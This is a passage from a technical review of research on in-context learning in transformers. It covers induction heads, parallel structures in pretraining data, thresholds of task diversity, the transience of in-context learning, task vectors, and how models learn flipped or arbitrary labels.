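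An influence score is only an estimate, so Chen, Luo and Pan checked it by retraining Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. During the period when induction heads normally form, they either ignored the most influential passages or added extra copies, changing at most 10% of the data. Ignoring the passages delayed or weakened the heads, while adding copies made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random passages had little effect.

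The researchers describe the first result as evidence that these passages are necessary and the second as evidence that they are sufficient. But the heads eventually reached similar scores either way, so the passages are better described as speeding up the heads' formation. Influential passages were spread evenly through training, so a sudden supply of suitable text can't explain why induction heads appear suddenly. The induction scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of passages during the critical period.

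The pattern of repetition seems to matter more than the content. Chen, Luo and Pan had another language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential passages and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this text raised induction scores by about 10–16% by the end of the period. The 160-million-parameter model benefited more from the 14-million-parameter model's patterns than from its own.

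In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads in these experiments, and the researchers present this as causal evidence that the heads produce it. But their measure, a version of the token-loss difference, compares the loss at token 500 with the average over the first 50 tokens, so it largely reflects copying. They did not test whether the same passages help a model with few-shot tasks. The extra repetitive text could also have improved late predictions in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out a hidden common cause.

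### Parallel phrases and few-shot tasks

Few-shot prompts often require more than copying, so models may learn to use them from different text than the text that teaches copying. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* that models learn this from pairs of phrases that follow the same template in the same passage. For example, an article might mention "Athens, the capital of Greece" and later "Cairo, the capital of Egypt". The first phrase shows the pattern that the second follows, even though neither was written as a worked example.

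To find such pairs automatically, they used the idea that practising on one phrase should help with the other:

1. Take a trained language model and measure the log probability it gives to the last token of the later phrase.
2. Train it for one small step on the earlier phrase.
3. Measure the log probability again. The larger the increase, the stronger the parallel.

To save time, they trained on 128 earlier phrases at once, which gave scores that correlated at 0.71 with the exact ones. The linked phrases were 343 tokens apart on average. Some were exact repetitions, but others shared only a grammatical form, a text format or a kind of fact, such as basketball players and their positions.

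The researchers then took GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters and trained them further on web text in which they had replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one. For comparison, they disrupted the same number of other tokens. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, including changing the tense of verbs, classifying synonyms and antonyms, and recognising palindromes, with 64 to 128 examples in each prompt. Accuracy here means the margin above random guessing:

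| Tokens replaced | Average relative drop in few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.5% |
| Tokens that depend on distant text but are not in parallel phrases | 17.5% |
| Parallel phrases, except those ending in the same two tokens | 37.9% |
| All parallel phrases | 51.1% |

Accuracy fell less in larger models, but still substantially. Disrupting all parallel phrases lowered it from 34.8 to 16.7 points above chance in the 345-million-parameter model, and from 38.7 to 24.0 in the largest.

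The models trained on disrupted parallel phrases had mainly become worse at using the examples in a prompt. They had not forgotten how to do the tasks, since after fine-tuning on 128 examples they did about as well as models trained on randomly disrupted text.

Repeated word pairs can't be the whole explanation, because leaving them intact prevented only part of the damage. Even on a task that only required copying the input, accuracy fell by 82% when the other parallel phrases were disrupted but the repeated pairs were not. Models therefore seem to transfer what they learn from one kind of pattern to another.

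This is good evidence that parallel phrases support few-shot learning, but not that they are necessary. The models could already learn in context before the experiment. Training on random tokens then taught them that patterns in the text were unreliable, which is harsher than giving them no practice. HAPAX, which excludes repeated tokens from the loss, left the text intact and did much less harm to abstractive tasks. Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained existing models further because starting from scratch would have been too expensive, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that never saw parallel phrases would develop the ability.

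Malu, Malu and colleagues (*Contrast Matters*, 2026) studied something closer to burstiness. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation, database queries and a language-parsing task, and varied how similar the worked examples in the prompt were to the item the model had to answer. Each translation prompt contained up to five examples.

When the examples were random, the models gradually stopped using them. In translation, they then gained so little from a closely related example that they did worse than models fine-tuned without any examples. When the examples were always similar, the models kept using them but learned less of the task in their weights. They also became more likely to copy an answer from the prompt whether or not it was relevant.

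Malu and colleagues got the best results by fine-tuning on a mixture of prompts with random examples, prompts with similar examples, and prompts with one similar example among random ones. They also added some paraphrases of the item itself. The models used related examples when they were available and generally did well without them. Related examples were needed to preserve in-context learning during fine-tuning, while unrelated ones taught the models when not to copy. The models had already been trained on huge amounts of text, so the experiment shows how to keep this ability but not how it first arises.

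## When does a model learn a new task instead of recalling a trained one?

In task learning, as opposed to task retrieval, a model works out a rule that it did not store in training. The two are hard to tell apart in a language model because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training data. With small models, researchers can train only on a fixed number of tasks from a family and then test on other tasks from the same family.

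### How many training tasks are enough?

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on regression problems like those of Garg and colleagues, but with eight inputs and noisy answers. Each task is a set of eight hidden weights. They drew M sets once and reused them throughout training, so M is the task diversity.

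Two ideal predictors served as benchmarks for the transformer. One performs task retrieval by applying Bayes' rule as if the M training tasks were the only possible ones. The other is ridge regression, which allows any weights from the normal distribution the training tasks were drawn from.

Suppose the input is a single number, the training tasks are y = x and y = −x, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. A prompt from the new task y = 2x contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query x = 3. Retrieval puts nearly all its weight on y = x, the closer training task, and predicts 3. Ridge regression estimates w = 10/5.25 ≈ 1.9 and predicts 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6.

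When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the transformer had an error that closely matched that of retrieval, so it did well on trained tasks and badly on new ones. When trained on more tasks, it began to beat retrieval on new ones, and with enough tasks it was about as accurate as ridge regression.

The effect of extra training changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more training moved the model towards retrieval, as expected, because retrieval gives the lowest possible training loss, but above it, more training moved the model towards ridge regression despite the higher loss. With 32,768 tasks, even the shortest run included about 3,900 prompts per task, so the model had been trained on every task many times.

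The model may have memorised the tasks imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues blurred the tasks in the retrieval formula by the amount that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better. The model may also have needed more training. In a smaller transformer, with a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, they quadrupled the training to two million steps. With few tasks, the model approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, and each doubling of the number of tasks delayed this reversal by about 40%. Near the threshold, the model instead kept approaching ridge regression until training ended.

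The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of inputs doubled, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 inputs to about 65,000 for 32. This growth is modest compared with that of the range of possible tasks, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Making the small model wider or deeper raised the threshold.

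Very simple models seem to need far fewer tasks. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single linear attention layer can learn regression from a small number of tasks. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves the training of such a layer exactly, which helps explain why the number of tasks matters. In the simplest version, a layer with D inputs has D² trainable weights, or 64 for eight inputs. If each training prompt has its own task and there are half as many prompts as weights, half of the directions in which the weights could move don't affect the training loss, so training can't distinguish the general solution from many others that fit the same prompts.

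For curved functions, it also matters whether the model applies a nonlinear transformation before or after attention. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compared one-layer models that apply a fixed transformation to the inputs before attention with models that learn a transformation to apply afterwards. Transforming the inputs first could give lower error on trained tasks when there were few tasks and plenty of training data, but transforming afterwards typically took fewer training prompts to reach low error.

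### Four strategies and their circuits

These regression experiments compare predictions but don't show how a model produces them. Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits in two-layer transformers trained on sequences from K Markov chains, which share the same ten symbols but have different transition probabilities. They drew the K chains once and reused them, so K is the task diversity.

They found four strategies, shown here for the earlier sequence "a b a c a b b a b c a":

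| Strategy | How the model predicts | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Count symbols | By how often each symbol has appeared, so a gets 5/11 | The first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and the first feed-forward layer turns the average into a prediction |
| Count pairs | By what has followed a so far, so b gets 3/4 | The induction circuit |
| Recall by symbols | Identifies the chain from its symbol frequencies, then uses its stored probabilities | The first attention layer averages as before, and both feed-forward layers combine the average with the current symbol |
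| Recall by pairs | Identifies the chain from its pairs, then uses its stored probabilities | The first layer encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and the second feed-forward layer decodes the result |

Recalling a chain takes less context than estimating one. Suppose b follows a 60% of the time, but follows it in three of the four cases in the context. Counting pairs gives 75%, because four observations are too few for an accurate estimate. A model that has identified the chain can predict 60%, but it has to store the probabilities of every training chain in its weights, and it fails on chains it never trained on.

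The circuit that recalls by pairs computes:

φ = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

prediction = ψ(s_n, φ)

Here λ encodes a pair of neighbouring symbols, φ is the average code, and ψ decodes that average together with the current symbol s_n. The code has to be more than a sum of one vector per symbol, so the circuit needs the first feed-forward layer. With sums, "a b a b a b" and "a a a b b b" would have the same average, although their pairs are very different.

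Gibson and colleagues regard φ as a task vector. To test this, they ran the model on a sequence from one chain but replaced its φ with the φ from a sequence generated by a second chain. The model then predicted according to the second chain's transition probabilities. During training, φ came to hold nearly all the information needed to identify the chain in use, which is 6 bits when there are 64 chains. It seems to encode the probability of each stored chain rather than the transition frequencies.

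But a task vector can also work without retrieval. The researchers built a model that had only this circuit and couldn't form an induction head. When φ had room for at least 100 numbers, one for each possible pair, and the training data had enough chains, the model did about as well on new chains as counting pairs would. So finding a task vector in a language model isn't enough to show that the model is recalling a trained task.

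### A race, then a capacity limit

All of the transformers began by counting symbols. With fewer than about 94 chains, they went on to recall by symbols and then, gradually, by pairs. With more than 94, they switched abruptly to counting pairs. Close to 94, the outcome depended on the random starting weights, so some runs on the same chains ended up recalling and others ended up counting pairs.

Gibson and colleagues explain this threshold as a race between circuits, like the one in Reddy's network. More chains take longer to memorise, but the induction circuit takes about the same time to form however many there are. If the model's prediction is a mixture of the two circuits' predictions, it can be written as:

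P = g × P_count + (1 − g) × P_recall

Training raises g, the counting circuit's share of the mixture, when counting predicts better than recall, and lowers it when recall predicts better. Each circuit's gradient is also multiplied by its share, so at g = 0.9 the recall circuit gets a tenth of its full gradient. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit the model ends up relying on, even if the other would eventually have reached a lower loss.

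They tested this by changing how quickly the induction circuit and memorisation developed. Reducing the gradient to the induction circuit's previous-token step slowed the circuit's development and roughly doubled the threshold. This change left the architecture the same, so a lack of capacity can't explain the doubling. Giving the second feed-forward layer the identity of the chain in use sped up memorisation and raised the threshold about tenfold.

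With between 94 and about 7,000 training chains, models counted pairs for a while and then moved towards recalling, which gives a lower loss on those chains. The delay before this change grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By this formula, the delay is four times as long with 6,000 chains as with 5,000, and with 7,000 the change never happens. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, because no finite training run can show that a model would never change. Another estimate of this threshold, based on the shrinking share of chains that the models memorised, was about 5,000.

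Gibson and colleagues think this upper threshold probably reflects limited capacity. In the simplified model, lengthening the task vector raised the corresponding threshold roughly exponentially until the vector had about 100 numbers. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, while changing the encoder made little difference. The difficulty therefore seems to be in turning a task vector into the right probabilities. They did not run the same tests on the full transformer, so the evidence for a capacity limit is weaker than the evidence for a race.

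Some earlier theories attributed the change from memorising to generalising to learning speed, and others to capacity. If Gibson and colleagues are right, both can matter in the same model, with speed determining which strategy develops first and capacity determining whether the model can eventually reach a lower loss by memorising. Raventós and colleagues' threshold looks more like the capacity limit, because it separates models that move towards retrieval with more training from models that don't, and it rose with the size of their small model.

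### In-context learning that fades

A model can also lose in-context learning after acquiring it, which researchers call transience. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the earlier experiments with handwritten characters but trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. The models' ability to use new labels from the prompt rose and then faded, even as the training loss kept falling. This was surprising because every training sequence contained labelled examples of the character the model had to label, so it could always copy the answer from the prompt.

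Changing the model or the data altered the timing:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider residual stream | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More classes | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More pictures per class | Higher peak up to a point, faster decline |
| Zipfian class frequencies, α = 1 | Much later peak, slow decline |
| Zipfian class frequencies, α = 2 | Never appeared |
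| Moderate penalty on large weights | No decline in the time tested, but little or no in-weights learning |

Singh and colleagues conjecture that training replaces a method that already works because attention always leaves a little weight on the wrong positions, so stored labels could reduce the loss slightly further.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied what replaces in-context learning when it fades during training. They used two-layer attention-only transformers and prompts with two labelled characters. Suppose that character X always had the label 24 in training and Y always had 25. In one test, the prompt swaps the labels and then asks for X's label. A model that copies from the prompt answers 25, while a model that relies on its weights answers 24. Their model gave the label from the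 prompt early in training and the label it was trained on later.

Yet the later model still depended on the prompt. Its accuracy was 98.7% when the prompt included the right label, even beside the wrong character, but barely above chance when that label was missing. The model had learned to use its weights to choose among the labels in the prompt, a hybrid that the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning.

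The change happened almost entirely in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to their own position. Replacing the second layer in earlier snapshots of the model with the one from the end of training hardly changed the model's behaviour, except at the very start of training. The same second-layer heads were therefore used in both strategies.

This sharing also helps explain why in-context learning appears even though it doesn't last. A new model learned very slowly on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when given a frozen second layer from a model that had finished ordinary training. The slowly developing hybrid strategy seems to supply a part that in-context learning needs. Once the hybrid had fully formed, though, in-context learning no longer appeared.

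The researchers also found that in-context learning persisted when the matching example was the same picture as the query, rather than another drawing of the same character. This fits the idea that imperfect matching puts in-context learning at a disadvantage. A 12-layer model trained this way also showed no sign of decline, although the ordinary 12-layer model hadn't completely lost the ability in the same time.

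### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, try to explain both the diversity threshold and transience with one formula. They treat a transformer's prediction as a weighted average of two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor considers only the trained tasks, and the generalising predictor considers the whole family. After N training steps on D tasks, the log odds of memorising over generalising are:

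log odds = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔC(D)

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, and ΔC is how much more complex that predictor is. The researchers estimate complexity from the size of each predictor's code and data after compression, so a longer list of stored tasks counts against memorising. The constants α and γ control how quickly training favours the better fit, and β sets how heavily complexity counts.

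Early in training, N is small, so complexity matters most and the model generalises. As N grows, the loss term can overtake it, and the model starts to memorise. The changeover comes when the log odds reach zero:

N* = [ΔC(D) / (γ ΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, the exponent is 2. If adding tasks then doubles the difference in complexity and halves the difference in loss, the ratio becomes four times as large and the changeover takes 16 times as long.

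Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification, and predicting draws from an urn of coloured balls. They fitted only the three constants, using a subset of the training conditions. The formula then accounted for about 97% of the variation in the transformers' regression predictions and did about as well on the other tasks. It also captured the effect of model size. Transformers with wider feed-forward layers were more likely to memorise, as if the penalty on complexity were smaller.

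These results challenge the idea of a permanent diversity threshold. In the urn experiments, even models trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising, whereas Raventós and colleagues had found that models above the threshold only moved closer to the general solution. A model that seems to be past the threshold may still be drifting towards memorising very slowly. But the formula also allows generalisation to last if there are so many training tasks that both predictors give nearly the same answers, because ΔL then approaches zero and N* can approach infinity.

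A short compressed program isn't necessarily easy for a transformer to implement, which the researchers consider the formula's crucial limitation. They also fitted the formula to behaviour on trained tasks, not new ones, and the last changeovers they observed came later than it predicted.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the term "non-Bayesian" for models that solve new tasks. Such a model isn't the best Bayesian predictor for its list of training tasks, but it can still be rational for a learner that favours simple solutions to generalise.

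*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that the generalising solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorising one, rather than a competitor to it, much as the first few terms of a series can approximate a complicated curve. A model learning to memorise would pass through this approximation first, so generalisation would be transient because it results from underfitting. This could explain why models generalise even when the loss doesn't reward it. The account is harder to reconcile with Gibson and colleagues' transformers, which used different circuits to count and to recall.

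### Trained and new tasks inside one model

A model can use different strategies for different prompts. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on regression, Markov chains and rolls of biased dice, and found that the same model could retrieve trained tasks and learn new ones.

They defined a task vector θ_k as the average residual stream for task k, given a long context, minus the average over all tasks. When the context is still ambiguous, the residual stream in the middle layers is approximately:

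h ≈ μ + Σ_k β_k θ_k + ν

Here μ is the average at that position, ν encodes the current token, and the β_k are positive and add up to one. In models trained on three tasks, each β_k closely followed the Bayesian probability of task k. If the rolls so far make die A 70% likely and dice B and C 15% each, the residual stream contains about 0.7θ_A + 0.15θ_B + 0.15θ_C. Replacing the β_k with random weights moved the model's predictions towards the corresponding mixture of tasks.

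A mixture of three stored tasks can't represent most new ones. To see how a model handles such tasks, Yan and colleagues made three common tasks 90% of the training data and divided the rest among a varying number of rare tasks. When there were few rare tasks, the residual stream on new tasks stayed largely within the space spanned by the three common task vectors, but when there were many, it moved into directions nearly at right angles to that space.

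Random directions in a large space are nearly orthogonal anyway, so this alone would be weak evidence. The researchers therefore removed each set of directions and measured how much of the benefit of context the model lost. At 100%, context no longer helps, and above that the model does even worse:

| Training data | Directions removed | Loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
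| Dice | Common task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | Orthogonal | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | Common task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | Orthogonal | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | Common task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | Orthogonal | 3% | 85% |

Removing the same number of random directions had an effect of 3% or less. The researchers searched for the orthogonal directions that mattered most for rare tasks, so large losses on new tasks are not very surprising. The small losses on common tasks are better evidence that the model handles new and common tasks separately.

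Yan and colleagues disagree with Gibson and colleagues about the importance of capacity. They conclude that the amount of data per task drives the switch to task learning. In their set-up, adding rare tasks leaves less data for each one. When they kept the data per task constant, the switch disappeared over the range they could test. Making the model 16 times wider only delayed the switch. Their conclusion fits the race explanation, since a model memorises a task more slowly when the task appears less often in training. Their results don't rule out a capacity limit with many more tasks or much longer training.

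Their framework also fails on some data. They took balanced strings of 20 brackets, such as "(())()…", and placed random digits between the brackets, keeping the brackets in order. The bracket string was the hidden task. A transformer learned to predict these sequences almost as well as possible, but its residual stream didn't settle into a task vector plus a code for recent tokens. Where the model had to match a bracket with one much earlier, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variation in the residual stream. The model seemed to keep track of the entire bracket sequence so far, not just how many brackets were still open.

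The framework worked for Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on up to ten previous ones. It fails when no fixed number of recent tokens is enough. Natural language also has long-range dependencies, and Yan and colleagues leave open which natural data have this kind of compact summary.

### What has been tested in language models

The thresholds of 94, 7,000 and 16,384 to 32,768 tasks all come from small models trained on artificial data, and none can be converted into a number for a language model. Raventós and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how to divide web text into tasks, let alone count them. Their results suggest that training on more text without more variety could make a model worse at new tasks, but they didn't test this on language.

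Transience is also unproven in large language models. In 2023, Singh and colleagues replaced the pictures with token vectors from LLaMA models and found the same rise and fall in in-context learning, but the transformers they trained were still small classifiers. They suggest that the many rare words in natural language may delay the decline, and warn that developers who only watch the training loss could miss a gradual decline.

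*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple model that switches between an in-context predictor and an in-weights one, depending on the training data. The researchers then fine-tuned a large language model on different collections of prompts and produced similar shifts. This shows that training data can change how much a language model relies on each kind of learning, but not that ordinary pretraining passes through the same stages.

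Yan and colleagues looked for their geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On familiar tasks, such as translating words into French, the residual stream approached the right task vector as the number of examples grew. On variants with an unnatural change to the input or the answer, the residual stream stayed nearly orthogonal to the familiar task vectors. Gemma 3 4B was a partial exception. They didn't remove any directions from these models, so they can't say whether the orthogonal part of the residual stream helps with unfamiliar tasks.

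In another experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was given statements by one of three invented personas. The weight on the correct persona rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 after 128. A Bayesian belief would move the same way, but nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for a persona, so only the general pattern can be compared.

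## How far beyond its training data does in-context learning reach?

Even without a list of a language model's training tasks, researchers can write prompts that are almost certainly new in a particular way. A prompt can contain:

- new tokens in a familiar pattern, such as a repeated string of random words
- new meanings for labels, such as "positive" for bad reviews
- a new task outside the trained range, such as a wave with a higher frequency than any in training
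- a new combination of familiar operations, such as replacing two words with their opposites and then swapping them.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so the claim that in-context learning "generalises" or "only memorises" is too vague to test.

### New tokens in a familiar pattern

Niu and colleagues gave models a sequence of random tokens, some unrelated tokens, and then the same sequence without its last token, which the models had to predict. The training data almost certainly don't contain these sequences, but every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters was right 93–100% of the time. The 160-million-parameter model was right 45–60% of the time, and smaller ones almost always failed.

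The researchers also tried harder versions of the task. In one, different random tokens interrupt the sequence each time, as in "K R T a b X Q … K R T c d X", where the answer is Q. In another, the examples show a rule about position, such as "copy the second of the four tokens":

| Task | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, no interruption | 98.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
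| Copy, 5 interrupting tokens | 64.9% | 84.4% | 97.3% |
| Copy, 10 interrupting tokens | 45.2% | 70.7% | 93.7% |
| Choose the first of four | 61.9% | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Choose the second of four | 12.8% | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Choose the third of four | 23.3% | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Choose the last of four | 62.6% | 90.1% | 99.1% |

The interruptions shouldn't affect a head that matches only the current token, because X comes just before Q both times. The drop in accuracy suggests that models rely partly on longer matches. For the middle positions, Pythia 12B was right about 25% of the time, the accuracy expected from copying one of the four tokens at random.

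Niu and colleagues then repeated the basic copying task with rarer tokens. Counting tokens in web-scale data takes a lot of computation, so they used each token's number in the model's vocabulary as a proxy for its frequency. Tokenizers usually add the most common character sequences first, so common tokens tend to have low numbers. Accuracy fell as the numbers rose, with a correlation of about −0.70 in Pythia 1.4B and 6.9B and −0.76 in Pythia 12B. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training but never closed.

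They conclude that copying is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, since such an algorithm would treat all tokens alike. The evidence against memorisation is strong, but the evidence against an algorithm is weaker. As they acknowledge, developers often train the tokenizer on different data from the model, so a token's number in the vocabulary only roughly tracks how common it is in the model's training data. The models also copied common whole words better than tokens from any part of the vocabulary, including the part with the lowest numbers, so being a whole word may matter separately from being common.

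An induction head can also give worse results on rare tokens because it compares vectors, and a model has less opportunity to learn good vectors for those tokens. In the "Vela Quist" example, a match score of 5 against four scores of 0 gave the right position 97% of the attention. If a poorly trained vector lowered that score to 2, the share would fall to e² / (e² + 4), or 65%, even though the head would be following the same procedure. Accuracy figures can't distinguish this from a different mechanism for rare tokens, but they do show that the rule "[A][B] … [A] → [B], for any A and B" is an idealisation.

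### New meanings for labels

Early experiments suggested that models hardly use the pairing of inputs and labels in the examples they are given. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on classification and multiple-choice questions. Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered performance by only 0–5 percentage points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text usually lowered it by 3–16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5–16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The models seemed to use the examples to identify what kind of text to expect and which answers were allowed, while relying on their weights for the task itself.

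But random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a new pairing. With two possible labels, they are right about half the time, so they don't consistently support any alternative. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by a team mostly at Google, instead tested flipped labels, which consistently support the opposite pairing. Every positive review in the examples was labeled "negative" and vice versa. The researchers scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score below 50%.

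When the labels in the prompt were flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels. The original GPT-3 models only fell to about chance, and smaller models changed little. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. The team concluded that overriding a label's normal meaning is an emergent ability of large models.

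Newer models can do it at much smaller sizes. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3 base models 12 labelled sentences, first with natural labels such as "animal" and "food", and then with the same labels exchanged. Their measure is a margin, the log probability of the label that fits the examples minus that of the other label. This lets them separate two influences on the answer:

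R = (natural margin + flipped margin) / 2

P = (natural margin − flipped margin) / 2

R is the part that follows the examples, and P is the part that follows the ordinary meaning of the labels. With natural labels the two add up, and with flipped labels they oppose each other:

| Qwen3 model | Natural margin | Flipped margin | R | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
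| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

A margin of 1.05 nats means that the 8-billion-parameter model gives the flipped label about 2.9 times as much probability as the usual one. The smallest model also learns from the examples, but they influence it about as strongly as the labels' usual meaning does, so the two effects cancel out. The influence of the examples grows faster with model size than that of the usual meaning, so the larger models don't need a separate skill to follow flipped labels.

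Gao and Gao also traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters handle arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar":

1. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence, such as "complaint", into the residual stream at the label that follows it.
2. At the end of the prompt, heads in later layers look for labels whose sentences belong to the same class as the query.
3. These heads copy the matching labels, and later parts of the model help to turn them into an answer.

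The later heads work like induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. In Qwen3-4B, replacing an example sentence with one from the other class moved the margin by 2.87 nats, compared with 0.08 nats for another sentence from the same class.

This mechanism helps explain why a label can be almost anything, since the model only has to copy it. But the model must already know how to distinguish the classes. Gao and Gao used distinctions that any language model learns in training, such as English versus Spanish or good versus bad. The model uses the prompt to connect a familiar distinction to a new word. This is more than recognising a known task but less than learning a new concept.

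### How completely do models accept a new meaning?

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) argues that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters can't override label meanings at all. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so even a model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score zero.

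In the same paper, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had an accuracy above 90% on two sets of film reviews when given no examples. One example with a flipped label lowered accuracy by 5–10 points. Eight lowered it by more than 40, and the model then gave the flipped answer about 52% of the time. The model was therefore responding to the examples, though it hadn't fully switched to the flipped labels.

With more examples, a model can switch fully to flipped labels, whose usual meanings are reversed, but this did not happen in every test. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a language model learned flipped labels for financial news, but it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models predicted flipped labels well above chance,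 then stopped improving and stayed less certain than they were about ordinary labels. These models learned arbitrary labels faster than flipped ones, as expected if a label's usual meaning interferes with learning from the examples.

The type of task matters too. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) asked models whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" swapped meanings, models that relied on the prompt alone struggled severely, while fine-tuned models did much better. By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model tested could learn flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. Some of these were state-space models, which have no attention heads, so this ability doesn't depend on the circuit that Gao and Gao found.

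Instruction tuning doesn't always make flipped labels harder to learn. Gao and Gao found that R and P were both about 2.5 times as large in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B as in the base model, at 7.30 and 6.75. The flipped margin, R − P, was therefore 0.55, slightly higher than the base model's 0.35. Flan-PaLM's poor performance on flipped labels may have come from the particular way Google tuned it.

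Models that process images can also learn new labels. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) tested four frontier models on images with arbitrary labels, and their accuracy with eight examples was 50–89%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned the arbitrary labels, but its accuracy with ordinary ones fell from 88% without examples to 12% with four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found that 16 examples greatly improved models' answers about altered images that contradict what they learned in training.

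Examples can also mislead a model about which answers are allowed. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) confirmed that random labels do little harm in newer base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. But when all eight examples had the same label and the correct answer was the other label, accuracy fell to 12% or less. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and never when all eight were.

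Liu also labeled each example with one of five nonsense words, following no consistent rule. The models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the sensible answer. Liu argues that this is inconsistent with Bayesian inference, because a Bayesian learner should learn nothing from varied nonsense. But the learner can infer from these labels that the answers are nonsense words. Similarly, the rule "always answer cat" fits eight "cat" labels perfectly. In both cases, the models may have inferred a reasonable task that the experimenter didn't intend.

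### Tasks outside the trained range

A task can also be new because its rule lies outside the range used in training. Distance from the training data is hard to define for language, so the clearest evidence comes from small transformers trained on numbers.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of regression problem as Garg and colleagues, but with a vector w of ten hidden weights scaled to length 1. The possible tasks therefore form the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. They trained the model only on tasks within an angle φ of a fixed pole on that sphere. An angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers all of it.

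When φ was below about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the trained region and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well across the whole sphere, including near the opposite pole, even though they had trained on only part of it.

But the untrained part was small. An angle of 120° covers 75% of a three-dimensional sphere and about 94% of a ten-dimensional one, because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator. The most distant untrained task is only 60° from a trained one. Every untrained task is also the negative of a trained task, so its answers are the same with the signs flipped.

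Still, the models did something that a Bayesian predictor limited to the trained region can't do. The best such a predictor can do with a task outside the region is to treat it as the nearest one inside. For two tasks separated by an angle a, the expected squared error is:

error = |w − w′|² = 2 − 2 cos a

When the training tasks extend φ = 120° from one pole of the sphere, tasks within 5° of the opposite pole are 55° to 60° from the nearest trained task. Using that nearest task to answer would give an error of 0.85 to 1, and always answering zero would give an error of 1. The transformers did far better, with results similar to least squares, which makes no assumption about where on the sphere the task lies.

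On familiar tasks, less general models (φ up to about 90°) beat least squares when the prompt had only a few examples, because they had learned which tasks were likely. Models trained on most of the sphere did not have this advantage.

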